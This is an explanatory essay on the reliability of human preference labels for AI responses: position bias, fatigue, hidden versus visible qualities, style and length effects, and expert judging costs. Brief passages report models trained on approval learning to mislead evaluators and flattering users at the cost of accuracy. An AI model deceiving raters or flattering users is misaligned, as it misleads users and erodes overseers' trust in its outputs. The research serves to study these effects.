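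Contrast with earlier answers is mainly a problem when raters give scores. A rater who has just read two superb answers may give the next one a 4 instead of a 5. If she is comparing two responses, the earlier answers make both look worse, so much of the effect cancels out, just as a rater's leniency does.

### What a position effect does to one choice

Suppose that raters treat whichever response they read first as if it were better by a d′ of 0.5. The probability that they choose the better response is then

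P(correct) = Φ((d′ + 0.5)/√2) if the better response comes first

P(correct) = Φ((d′ - 0.5)/√2) if it comes second

| True difference | Better response first | Better response second | Average of both orders | No position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (d′ = 1) | 86% | 64% | 75% | 76% |
| Slight (d′ = 0.2) | 69% | 42% | 55% | 56% |

The better response wins in either order when the difference is clear, but usually loses if it comes second and the difference is slight. A developer who always showed a slightly improved model's responses second would see the model lose 58% of its comparisons and might abandon it.

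If the order is random, the average is only about one percentage point lower than it would be without the bias. A reward model that scores each response on its own isn't given the response's position, so with enough randomly ordered pairs it will produce almost the same scores as if it had been trained on unbiased raters' judgments. Randomising the order also takes very little effort. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real ones from a discussion platform, randomised the order separately for each item, as is typical.

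Random order does not correct individual labels, however. If the better of two similar responses came second, the label is still more likely to be wrong than right. Such errors matter little in a large training set, but they do matter if someone uses a single label to decide which answer to publish or which example to keep.

A developer who needs individual labels can show the same pair to two raters in opposite orders and keep the pair only if both choose the same response. With a d′ of 1, 91% of the remaining labels are right, but the developer discards 40% of the pairs. With a d′ of 0.2, the developer discards more than half of the pairs, and only 61% of the remaining labels are right, because reversing the order cancels the bias but doesn't make the responses easier to tell apart.

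A judge model that reads both responses together can learn to favour a position, unlike a reward model that sees one response at a time. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that scored 94.9% in a test where the preferred response always came first. When it was shown each pair in both orders, it favoured whichever response came first in 75.8% of the pairs, so most of that accuracy came from the order. It had this bias even though the order was random during training.

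### Balanced orders

With two items, balancing is simple because half of the judges can get A first and half can get B first. With four items, rotating the order so that the judges taste ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC puts each item in each position once. This balances position effects, but not the effect of the preceding item, since B comes straight after A for three of the four judges and never after C or D. If A is very salty, it will hurt B's ratings far more often than the others'.

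A Williams design avoids this by also balancing what comes immediately before each item:

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item still appears once in each position, but now it also follows each of the others exactly once. If A makes the next item taste bland, the effect falls equally on B, C and D. With an odd number of items, the researcher needs a second square with every row reversed, so five items need ten orders.

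The design balances only which item comes immediately before each one, so an aftertaste that lasts for two glasses can still distort the results. It also leaves some contrast effect because no item ever follows itself. The worst product always comes after something better and the best after something worse, which slightly exaggerates the differences between them.

For text, developers can use a Williams design to order the types of task. If a rater works on poems, code, medical questions and summaries in one session, the design ensures that summaries don't always come last, when she is most tired, or always follow code. Otherwise the developer could mistake the effects of task order for a property of summaries.

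The order of words on the answer form can matter too. Castura (2009), in *Do panellists donkey vote in sensory Choose-All-That-Apply questions?*, found that people at tastings ticked flavour words more often when the words were in the leftmost column of the form. The differences between columns were only 2.5 to 3.6%, but a word got 10–20% more ticks when it was in first position. Castura recommends rotating the words, and it makes sense to do the same with the criteria in a long rubric.

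### Position bias in people who rate text

Few studies seem to have measured position bias in people who rate AI text, and most of the evidence comes from checks on finished datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public dataset from NVIDIA, reports one of the more detailed checks. Three to five raters usually judged each pair, and the researchers combined their labels into one preference. The combined preference favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs, the first in 36.5%, and neither in the rest.

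Pairs where the winner was only slightly better accounted for 3.7 points of that 5.1-percentage-point gap. This fits position bias, which influences close pairs most. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The raters' separate helpfulness scores also favoured the second response, by 5.4 points, but this doesn't settle the question because raters gave those scores while looking at the same two responses.

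NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, shows no such gap. The average preference across its 40,476 comparisons was -0.003 on a scale from -3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. The margin of error is about 0.02, so any overall lean towards one side was tiny. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when positions were randomised. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time on the same data.

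This is good evidence that human raters, as a group, do not strongly favour one side. It is weaker evidence that position has no effect, because a dataset with many easy pairs can look balanced even when position decides many of the close ones. For example, raters who favour the first response by a d′ of 0.5 will pick the first of two equally good responses 64% of the time. But if every pair has a clear winner, with a d′ of 3, they will pick the first response in only 52% of pairs, because the difference in quality nearly always decides the choice.

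Raters' opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. If one rater picks the left response 60% of the time and another picks the right one 60% of the time, the total looks even. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives figures for individual raters, though for images. The raters chose option A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. The rater at 70% had a strong position bias if the order was random, but otherwise option A may have been the better image more often.

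The same confusion arises in *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well people and models understand persuasion. It measures position bias in models by comparing how often they choose the first and second options, but warns against reading its human figures this way because the correct answer was usually second in the examples people saw. Someone who got everything right would therefore appear to favour the second option.

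In their study of translations, Gao and colleagues chose not to test people for position bias because they worried that raters who saw the same pair again in reverse order might remember their first answer. They did test language models, which on average made the same judgement about 66% of the time when the translations swapped places.

Their worry about memory is reasonable, but it applies only to experiments that show a rater the same pair twice. A researcher could instead show each pair once to many raters, with half of them seeing A first and half seeing B first. Any difference between the two groups' choices beyond chance would come from the order. To find out whether the bias grows as responses get closer in quality, the researcher could plant large differences in some pairs and small ones in others.

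The evidence from AI judges on that last question is mixed. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that position influenced speech-judging models more when the clips were closer in quality, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Gao and colleagues did not find this pattern, as several models were at least as consistent on translations that people had trouble agreeing on as on the others. Neither result shows how people would behave, because a language model's bias can come from its training, while a person's may come from memory or fatigue.

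### Adaptation, tiredness and boredom

Tasters and raters may both say they are tired after a long session, but the causes can differ. Adaptation dulls the senses. A taster may stop noticing a smell, but her nose recovers after a break, and she can rinse her mouth with water. Mental tiredness reduces attention, so a rater may skip a paragraph or forget to check a claim. Boredom reduces motivation, so a rater who could still do the work well stops trying.

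Tasters also experience sensory-specific satiety, meaning they enjoy a flavour less after repeated exposure. Unlike with adaptation, they may still taste it as clearly as before. Raters could react to style in a similar way. They may find a cheerful opening compliment friendly in the first answer but irritating by the fortieth. Their dislike would be genuine, but a user who reads one answer a day might not share it.

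Tiredness may make a rater's impressions more variable, which lowers d′. If her impressions become 50% more variable late in the day, a difference that had a d′ of 1 drops to 0.67, and she is right 68% of the time instead of 76%. Each label then carries less than half as much information. A tired rater might instead fall back on a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, which is worse for training if other tired raters use the same shortcut.

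### How many samples a taster can judge

Sensory scientists usually limit a laboratory session to five or six samples, although one earlier experiment found no harm with up to 12. The judges in Hodgson's study, who rated wine from the same bottle so inconsistently, tasted 30 glasses. Fatigue may partly explain their inconsistency, but Hodgson did not compare long sessions with short ones.

Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, did make that comparison. They had 322 Korean women rate almond drinks and 287 rate vegan ramen. Some tasted only a target product, and others tasted it as one of two or four drinks, or three or five ramens. Some did this in one laboratory session, and others at home, with no more than one sample a day.

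The number of samples did not significantly affect the target drink's score, but it did affect the target ramen's. On a scale from 1 to 9, the ramen scored 7.2 when it was the only sample and 6.4 when people tasted it with other samples. It scored no lower among five samples than among three. If fatigue were the main cause, the score should have been lower with five, so people may have judged the ramen more harshly because they could compare it with the other samples.

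Order affected scores only in the laboratory. The target ramen scored 7.3 when people tasted it first and 5.4 when they tasted it fifth. The target almond drink instead scored highest when people tasted it last. This may be a contrast effect, since the drink was clearly better than its rivals and could have seemed especially good after them, whereas the ramens were close in quality. At home, where people had at least a day between samples, neither product's score depended significantly on order.

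Yoon and colleagues attribute the laboratory results to contrast, carry-over and satiety. The ramen participants may also have been full, since each sample was about 130 grams of noodles and soup, and anyone who reached the fifth bowl had already been served more than half a kilogram. The participants also chose their own groups, and people who volunteered to taste five ramens may differ from those who preferred to taste one. The study is good evidence that serving products together changes how much people like them, but it is little evidence about whether tired people judge less accurately, because there is no correct answer to how much someone should like a product.

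Raters who work from home choose their own hours, which a second experiment suggests does little harm. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls*, posted six snacks to each of 300 people. One group ate them at any time and in any order, another followed a set order, and the third followed a set order and ate one every two days. The three groups' average liking scores did not differ significantly. But the snacks ranged from potato chips to apple sauce, so the differences between them were probably large enough to show up even if some raters were careless.

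Some people in the experiment who received a reminder thought they had to finish at once, so they rated all their remaining snacks together instead of following the schedule. Developers who send raters a reminder before a deadline may get the same reaction, and they will not be able to identify the rushed labels unless the software records when raters made them.

### Warming up

Judges can also improve during a session. A taster has nothing to compare her first sample with. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier research in which people distinguished less between products when they tasted them first, possibly because they were still getting used to the scale. Later samples give judges more experience and a wider frame of reference, which can make them more sensitive even as adaptation and fatigue make them less so.

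The first sample can therefore get the highest score even though people judge it least precisely. A simple remedy is to start with a practice sample and discard its score. Raters could likewise begin each session with a few pairs that don't count.

For text, the warm-up could last much longer, since a rater has to learn the instructions as well as the scale. For example, the six raters who used a new screen to rank summaries agreed more on the last 100 documents than on average. A developer who compared only the first and last hours of a project might find no change because learning had offset tiredness. Plotting accuracy on planted errors at regular intervals would be better, since it would reveal a rise followed by a fall.

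### Long responses, pay and drift

Reading responses takes longer than a tasting, which takes seconds. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, responses averaged 1,695 characters, and raters also had to read earlier conversation averaging 2,638 characters. Two responses and the conversation come to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words of ordinary English. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs four minutes to read everything once, before she checks any facts. In an eight-hour day she could read 120 such comparisons, or about 120,000 words, the length of a novel.

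Conversations also vary widely around these averages, from a single line to pages of text, so a limit on the number of comparisons per session is a poor way to control a rater's workload. A limit on words or minutes would be better, though difficulty also matters, since a page of code may take longer to judge than ten pages of chat.

Raters may actually spend much less time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember their users, gave each participant 15 pairs of responses in a task of about 30 minutes, or at most about two minutes per pair. That may be enough for people to choose which answer to their own question they prefer, but it would not be enough to check a long answer for errors.

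Paying raters per comparison gives them a reason to hurry. A rater who earns $1 per comparison makes $15 an hour if she reads everything and takes four minutes on each, but $30 if she skims and takes two. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a bored rater can still skim and spend the rest of the time on something else. Either way, developers need to check accuracy as well as speed, because a fast rater may be careless or may just be good at the job.

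Labels can also drift over weeks or months, so that the same pair would get a different label later in the project. Raters may learn what the developer rewards, forget part of the instructions or become harder to impress. Drift is hard to detect because the responses change too. If raters use "significantly better" less often in June than in January, their standards may have risen, or the model's responses may have become more alike.

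Changing the company that supplies raters halfway through a project can also look like drift, because preferences could suddenly seem to weaken for reasons unrelated to the model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that raters from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and code tasks, gave stronger judgements than raters from Translated, who judged the multilingual tasks and more often called a response "slightly better". The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give strong judgements, but the tasks also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

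Filtering can hide these problems. For the earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed too much. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84, partly because removing labels that disagree necessarily raises agreement. Filtering may protect the training data from tired raters' mistakes, but it also removes labels needed to study their fatigue.

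### Repeating pairs to find fatigue

Giving a rater the same pair again is the most direct way to see whether her judgements have changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time. When they had first called a response much better, they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better.

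The researchers then tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" label. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 59% comes from 29 comparisons, and a gap this size between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure fatigue. After three days, a participant could have changed her mind, forgotten what she wanted from the question or been guessing both times.

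To isolate fatigue, developers need to vary when the repeats occur. Some pairs should appear early in one session and early in another, and others should appear early in one session and late in another. Suppose a rater is right 85% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired, with independent errors. Two fresh judgements will match this often:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 75%

A fresh judgement and a tired one will match less often:

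0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64%

The difference between the two rates indicates fatigue. If a rater changes her mind for other reasons, such as new instructions, both rates should fall by a similar amount. Reliably detecting a gap of this size takes about 300 repeats of each kind, so developers would usually have to combine the results of many raters. They should also leave several days between repeats so raters are less likely to remember their answers.

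Repeating pairs may not reveal that a tired rater is using a shortcut. If she always picks the longer response, she will choose the same one every time and look perfectly consistent. Reversing the order of the repeated pair exposes a rater who always picks the response on the left, because she will contradict herself. To detect a rater who picks by length, developers can include pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better. If she gets these right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon, she needs shorter sessions.

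## Qualities visible on reading and qualities that must be checked

A tired rater who picks the longer response is relying on something she can see instead of something she would have to check. Fresh raters do this too, because even careful reading reveals only some of a response's qualities. Economists have a way of sorting the qualities of things people buy that is also useful here.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

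In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience qualities, which they learn about only by using the product. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of tinned tuna is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he has to trust the surgeon that he needed the operation.

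One response can have all three kinds of quality. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked several language models how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made by soaking sloes, the fruit of the blackthorn, in gin. A reader can see whether the recipe is clearly laid out. She has to make the drink and wait a few months to find out whether it tastes good. If the response also included the claim that sloes prevent heart disease, she could drink sloe gin for years without learning whether this is true.

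| Quality of a response | Kind | How a rater could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, tone and format | Search | Read the response |
| Following an obvious instruction, such as a word limit | Search | Compare the response with the request |
| Usefulness in practice | Experience | Act on the advice and wait |
| Hidden bugs | Experience, or credence if they never cause a visible failure | Run the code on the input that breaks it |
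| Factual accuracy | Credence for most readers | Look up each claim or ask an expert |
| Omissions | Credence for most readers | Know what the response should have included |

Whether a quality is visible on reading depends on who is judging. One of the sloe gin recipes described sloes as "prune plums", which are a different fruit. Someone who picks sloes every autumn would notice the mistake at once, but many raters would miss it.

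Raters are also worse placed than buyers because they rarely use what they judge. A rater who prefers a bad sloe gin recipe never finds out, though a user who makes it eventually does. Experience qualities are therefore about as hard for raters to judge as credence qualities. Leike contrasts smartphones, which buyers can compare, with food supplements, which they would need a laboratory to test. Much of a typical response is closer to the supplements.

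Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to look up. Comparing two responses can help. If one recipe says to prick the berries and the other doesn't, the rater at least knows to check whether that step matters. The comparison won't help if both responses leave out the same step.

### How visible qualities stand in for hidden ones

When people can't observe a quality, they often judge it by another that tends to go with it. This is sensible as long as the two do go together. For example, someone who takes care over facts often takes care over spelling too, so correct spelling is some evidence of accuracy.

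Suppose a rater sees two answers, one accurate and one not. Of accurate answers, 80% are well written, and of inaccurate ones, 40% are. She can't check the facts, so she picks the better written answer and guesses if she sees no difference. She will be right

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 70%

of the time, which is quite good for someone who has checked nothing. But if a developer trains a model on her choices, it will learn to write well whether or not it has the facts right. Once all its answers are well written, the same rater is right only 50% of the time.

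A model can also learn to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training small models on human approval made people more likely to misjudge the models' answers under time limits.

### Which errors raters catch

Hosking and colleagues tested which errors people notice in 900 responses to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Most came from four language models and the rest from people. One group of online workers checked each response for ten types of error. Another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

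The workers agreed most on whether a response had refused a reasonable request, with a score of 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, the chance-corrected measure for lopsided data. They agreed least on whether it contained a factual error, at 0.64. Refusals also lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies (misstatements of something in the request) lowered it much less. People may have minded these errors less or not noticed them.

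A second experiment suggests that they often didn't notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". New workers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows how many responses each group thought contained an error, leaving out refusals:

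| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, workers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The responses with assertive wording had the most factual errors, but the workers reported the fewest in them. The workers found less than a tenth as many as the researchers did, compared with about a fifth as many in responses written without a style instruction. The cautious responses had fewer factual errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but they were not always accurate. One offered to explain ordinary gin instead and said that distilling it removes the alcohol.

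The gap between workers and researchers is too large to be chance, but the effect of the wording is less certain. The 300 checked responses were spread over five instructions, so each of the researchers' percentages comes from roughly 60 responses and no more than about 15 errors. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. However, the pattern in the workers' reports held when Hosking and colleagues grouped responses by how assertive people found them, regardless of the instruction.

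Workers also missed some errors that were visible in the text. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while the workers found it in 1.2%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, but the reader has to remember what came earlier. The workers reported slightly more formatting errors than the researchers did.

Hosking and colleagues told workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. A typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven types of error, which leaves little time to look anything up.

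Assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that people rewarded confidence itself. Training on such scores will probably still make a model more assertive, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### Length, bold text and completeness

The largest recent study of presentation uses votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes that had a clear winner. They added differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

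P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB + g × style difference)))

Here rA and rB are the strengths of the models that wrote the responses, and g measures how strongly one style feature is associated with winning. The actual analysis had a separate g for each of 13 features, including length, lists, bold text and sentence length.

A response had 11.0% higher odds of winning if it used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival. The same difference in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in variety of vocabulary by 16.8%. These effects are small in any single vote, equivalent to win rates of 52.6%, 52.0% and 53.9% between two otherwise equal responses. But a model that always uses bold text has the advantage in every vote. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

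Voters may have had good reasons to let style influence them, since bold text can help a reader find the answer and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability more closely than the original did, as it should have if style had merely misled voters. They sensibly recommend publishing both rankings.

Website visitors may also read less carefully than paid raters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the dataset, warns that some visitors may vote without reading both responses carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. It adds that a slow response may lose votes regardless of its content.

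Even experts often prefer an answer that they don't rate as more accurate or less harmful. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians. In 5,168 of them, the clinician also scored both answers on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answer scored no higher than the other on accuracy in 39.0% of these comparisons and no higher on harmlessness in 46.0%. The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

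This conclusion is too strong, because the two answers had tied scores in nearly all of those cases. The preferred answer scored lower on accuracy in only 2.1% of comparisons and on harmlessness in only 4.0%. When clinicians scored the two answers differently for accuracy, they preferred the more accurate one about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%. A fairer conclusion is that clinicians often choose between answers they consider equally safe, so they must choose on other grounds.

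Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the two groups scored 0.588 and 0.551. Combined, along with two minor features, they scored 0.731, far less than the sum of their separate scores, so the two groups largely overlap. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but that label doesn't seem to fit completeness, since an incomplete medical answer may leave out a warning.

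The more serious problem is that the same clinician supplied both the choice and the scores. If she missed a wrong dose, she would score the answer as accurate and might also prefer it, so her choice would match her scores despite the error. The study can show whether clinicians' choices match their own view of safety, but not whether that view is correct.

The clinicians' favourite model was gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for style. It failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-place model. The comparison is rough because the models did not all answer the same questions, but this pattern is what we would expect if presentation helps a model win votes.

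### Agreement with the user

People notice immediately when a response agrees with them, but they may not learn until much later whether it was right to agree. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the person asking for advice was in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. In both experiments, people rated the quality of responses that took their side about 9% higher and trusted the model more. They also became less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

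The experiment with imagined conflicts is closer to paid rating, because raters usually judge responses to somebody else's question. In that experiment, flattery worked even on people who were only imagining that they were the ones receiving it.

People also choose flattery when they can compare it with the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering model, a neutral one and a challenging one. When choosing which to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering model, against 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who picked another model to say their choice gave the most useful advice. They seem to have valued feeling understood, which is a real benefit, rather than mistaking flattery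 for good advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much this preference might reduce accuracy. They used different instructions to make an "objective" version of a model, which put accuracy before agreement, and two flattering versions, then compared all three with the ordinary model. In an automated test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. But about 400 people who used the models to discuss policy questions or improve an email found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

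These people didn't see the conversations from the accuracy test. They discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The study therefore shows that people dislike a manner that goes with accuracy under pressure, but not that they would prefer an answer they knew to be wrong.

People did not rate the extra-flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary model. One likely reason is that the ordinary model was already agreeable. On one test of stated opinions, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. A developer who trains on approval may therefore get a fairly agreeable model rather than an extremely flattering one. The figures from Naveed and Fain suggest that even this could reduce accuracy a lot.

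### Halo effects and missing scales

A rater who likes a response may give it credit for qualities she hasn't checked. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking*, a study of tortilla chips, describes the effect as a common error among untrained tasters. Someone who loves the flavour of a chip may rate it as crunchier.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. Workers correctly rated it below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, and they marked it as irrelevant. However, they also tended to mark it as less factual and more self-contradictory. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate description of a kettle should have counted as factual even if the request was about a tent.

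Tasters can also record a judgement on the wrong scale when the right one is missing. For example, a company might add a strawberry aroma to a sweet drink and ask people to rate only its sweetness. They notice the change but have only one scale on which to report it, so they rate the drink as sweeter. If they can also rate fruitiness, the extra sweetness tends to disappear from their ratings. Sensory scientists call this halo dumping, and Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, examined it in tests where tasters rate how a sensation changes over time.

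The same could happen with text. If a rater finds a response smug but can score only its accuracy and completeness, the smugness may lower one of those scores. Adding a question about tone is an easy precaution, but it won't remove every halo effect. Hosking's workers had a question about relevance and still marked the irrelevant responses down for accuracy.

### The cost of judging professional work

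The judging advantage is the time it takes to produce a response divided by the time it takes to judge one at a stated accuracy. It should be large for qualities visible on reading and small for those that must be checked. Two projects that test AI on professional work recorded both production time and judging time.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. A task might involve writing a legal memo or a revenue forecast from a set of files. On 220 tasks, the professionals estimated that the work took them an average of 404 minutes, while judging took 109, so doing the work took 3.7 times as long as judging it. In wages, the work cost 4.2 times as much, at $361 compared with $86. Another table in the paper gives a longer average task time of 9.49 hours, which would raise the time ratio to 5.2.

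The accuracy was modest for nearly two hours of expert attention. Pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with either side. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, each expert was right about 82% of the time. This estimate is probably too high, because the human's work usually won, which makes chance agreement more likely. Two experts who each picked the human's work 70% of the time at random would agree on 58% of comparisons, so the experts' agreement after correction for chance would be only about 0.30. When other experts reviewed the losing work from OpenAI's GPT-5, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings.

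Visible faults mattered even to experts. GPT-5 made few mistakes in following instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in its PDF files. Prompting it to check its work, including the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The experts weren't necessarily being superficial, since a client would also object to black squares in a report.

An advantage of 3.7 does not mean that handing a task to a model saves time. Suppose an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. With w as the share of attempts that are good enough, the expected time in minutes is

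model's time + 109 + (1 - w) × 404

With GPT-4o, an older model whose work was good enough 12.5% of the time, this comes to 464 minutes, an hour longer than doing the task without the model. With GPT-5, at 39.0%, it comes to 360 minutes. If the model's own time is negligible, the expert breaks even when w is 109/404, or 27%, which is one divided by the judging advantage. The calculation leaves out the consequences of errors that the expert misses, which could be serious, as reviewers rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

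In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report a much higher advantage. They collected 240 freelance projects, in areas such as animation, architecture and game design, that had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version, an advantage of 152. For the median project, which took 11.5 hours, the advantage would still be about 60.

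Judging was fast largely because most of the work was obviously bad. Some agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or files that wouldn't open. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Individual evaluators may have accepted more than 2.5%, since the final verdict was a majority of three. Even so, the agreement rate is weak evidence that they could recognise good work.

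The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. This took 17.4 minutes, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether either deliverable was better.

The choice of projects raised the advantage too. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that people couldn't easily evaluate on a website, such as the hidden parts of a web application, or that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a site's position in search results. In Nelson's terms, they left out projects whose main qualities show only in use. This was reasonable for a practical benchmark, but it means the 152 doesn't apply to freelance work in general.

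The paper predicts that evaluators will agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and that they may need more time and experience. That prediction matters more now that Claude Fable 5.2 has succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, as reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Evaluators can no longer reject nearly everything at a glance, so 11.4 minutes may not be enough.

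Computer code is harder still to judge by looking. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers. When they could use AI tools, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The tools have improved a lot since then. The 9% also doesn't measure how many bugs got through, so it can't be used to estimate how much easier judging code is than writing it.

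### A short reply and a long document

Whether judging a short chat reply is easier than writing one depends almost entirely on which quality the rater judges. Suppose someone who knows how to make sloe gin would take 15 minutes to write a 200-word recipe. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of responses, which pays for about 1.4 minutes of work at £13 an hour. In that time, a rater can probably tell which of two recipes is easier to follow. To find out which is more accurate, she might have to look up five claims in each recipe, which would take 20 minutes at two minutes a claim.

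A long document has the same problem on a larger scale. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes to say which version was better, but tracing every figure in a financial report to its source might take 300. The 15, 20 and 300 minutes in this table are guesses, and the other times come from the studies:

| Judgement | Time to produce | Time to judge | Judging advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recipe is easier to follow | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 11 |
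| Which recipe is more accurate | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.75 |
| Which professional document is better | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |
| Whether every figure in it is right | 404 minutes | 300 minutes | 1.3 |
| Whether a client would accept a project that usually fails | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes | 152 |

Checking the recipe's accuracy is the only case here in which judging takes longer than writing, because the writer already knows the recipe and the rater has to look everything up for two responses. A rater who also makes sloe gin every year would need far less time, which is one reason to pay for experts.

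### What helps raters check

The easiest improvement is to ask raters to look for mistakes before they choose. Hosking and colleagues also asked the workers who had checked for errors to give each response an overall score. These scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who had only judged overall quality. Checking first should therefore make mistakes count for more, although it may also draw raters' attention away from qualities they weren't asked to check, as a rubric can.

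Sources help only if raters have time to read them. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) built *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. People without a time limit answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but people given the same passages and a tight time limit could answer only about half. The questions were written to be hard to answer by skimming, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions. But some errors in a summary are just as hard to find by skimming, such as leaving out an exception that appears once in a long report.

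AI-written critiques can reduce the time a rater spends searching for flaws. Leike reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people found 50% more flaws when a model suggested possible ones. He was surprised by the size of the gain, because the task was not hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were. He suggests that the raters may not have been very careful on their own, or that even a fairly weak model may be good at noticing random flaws. If the first explanation is right, paying raters to slow down might produce some of the same gain.

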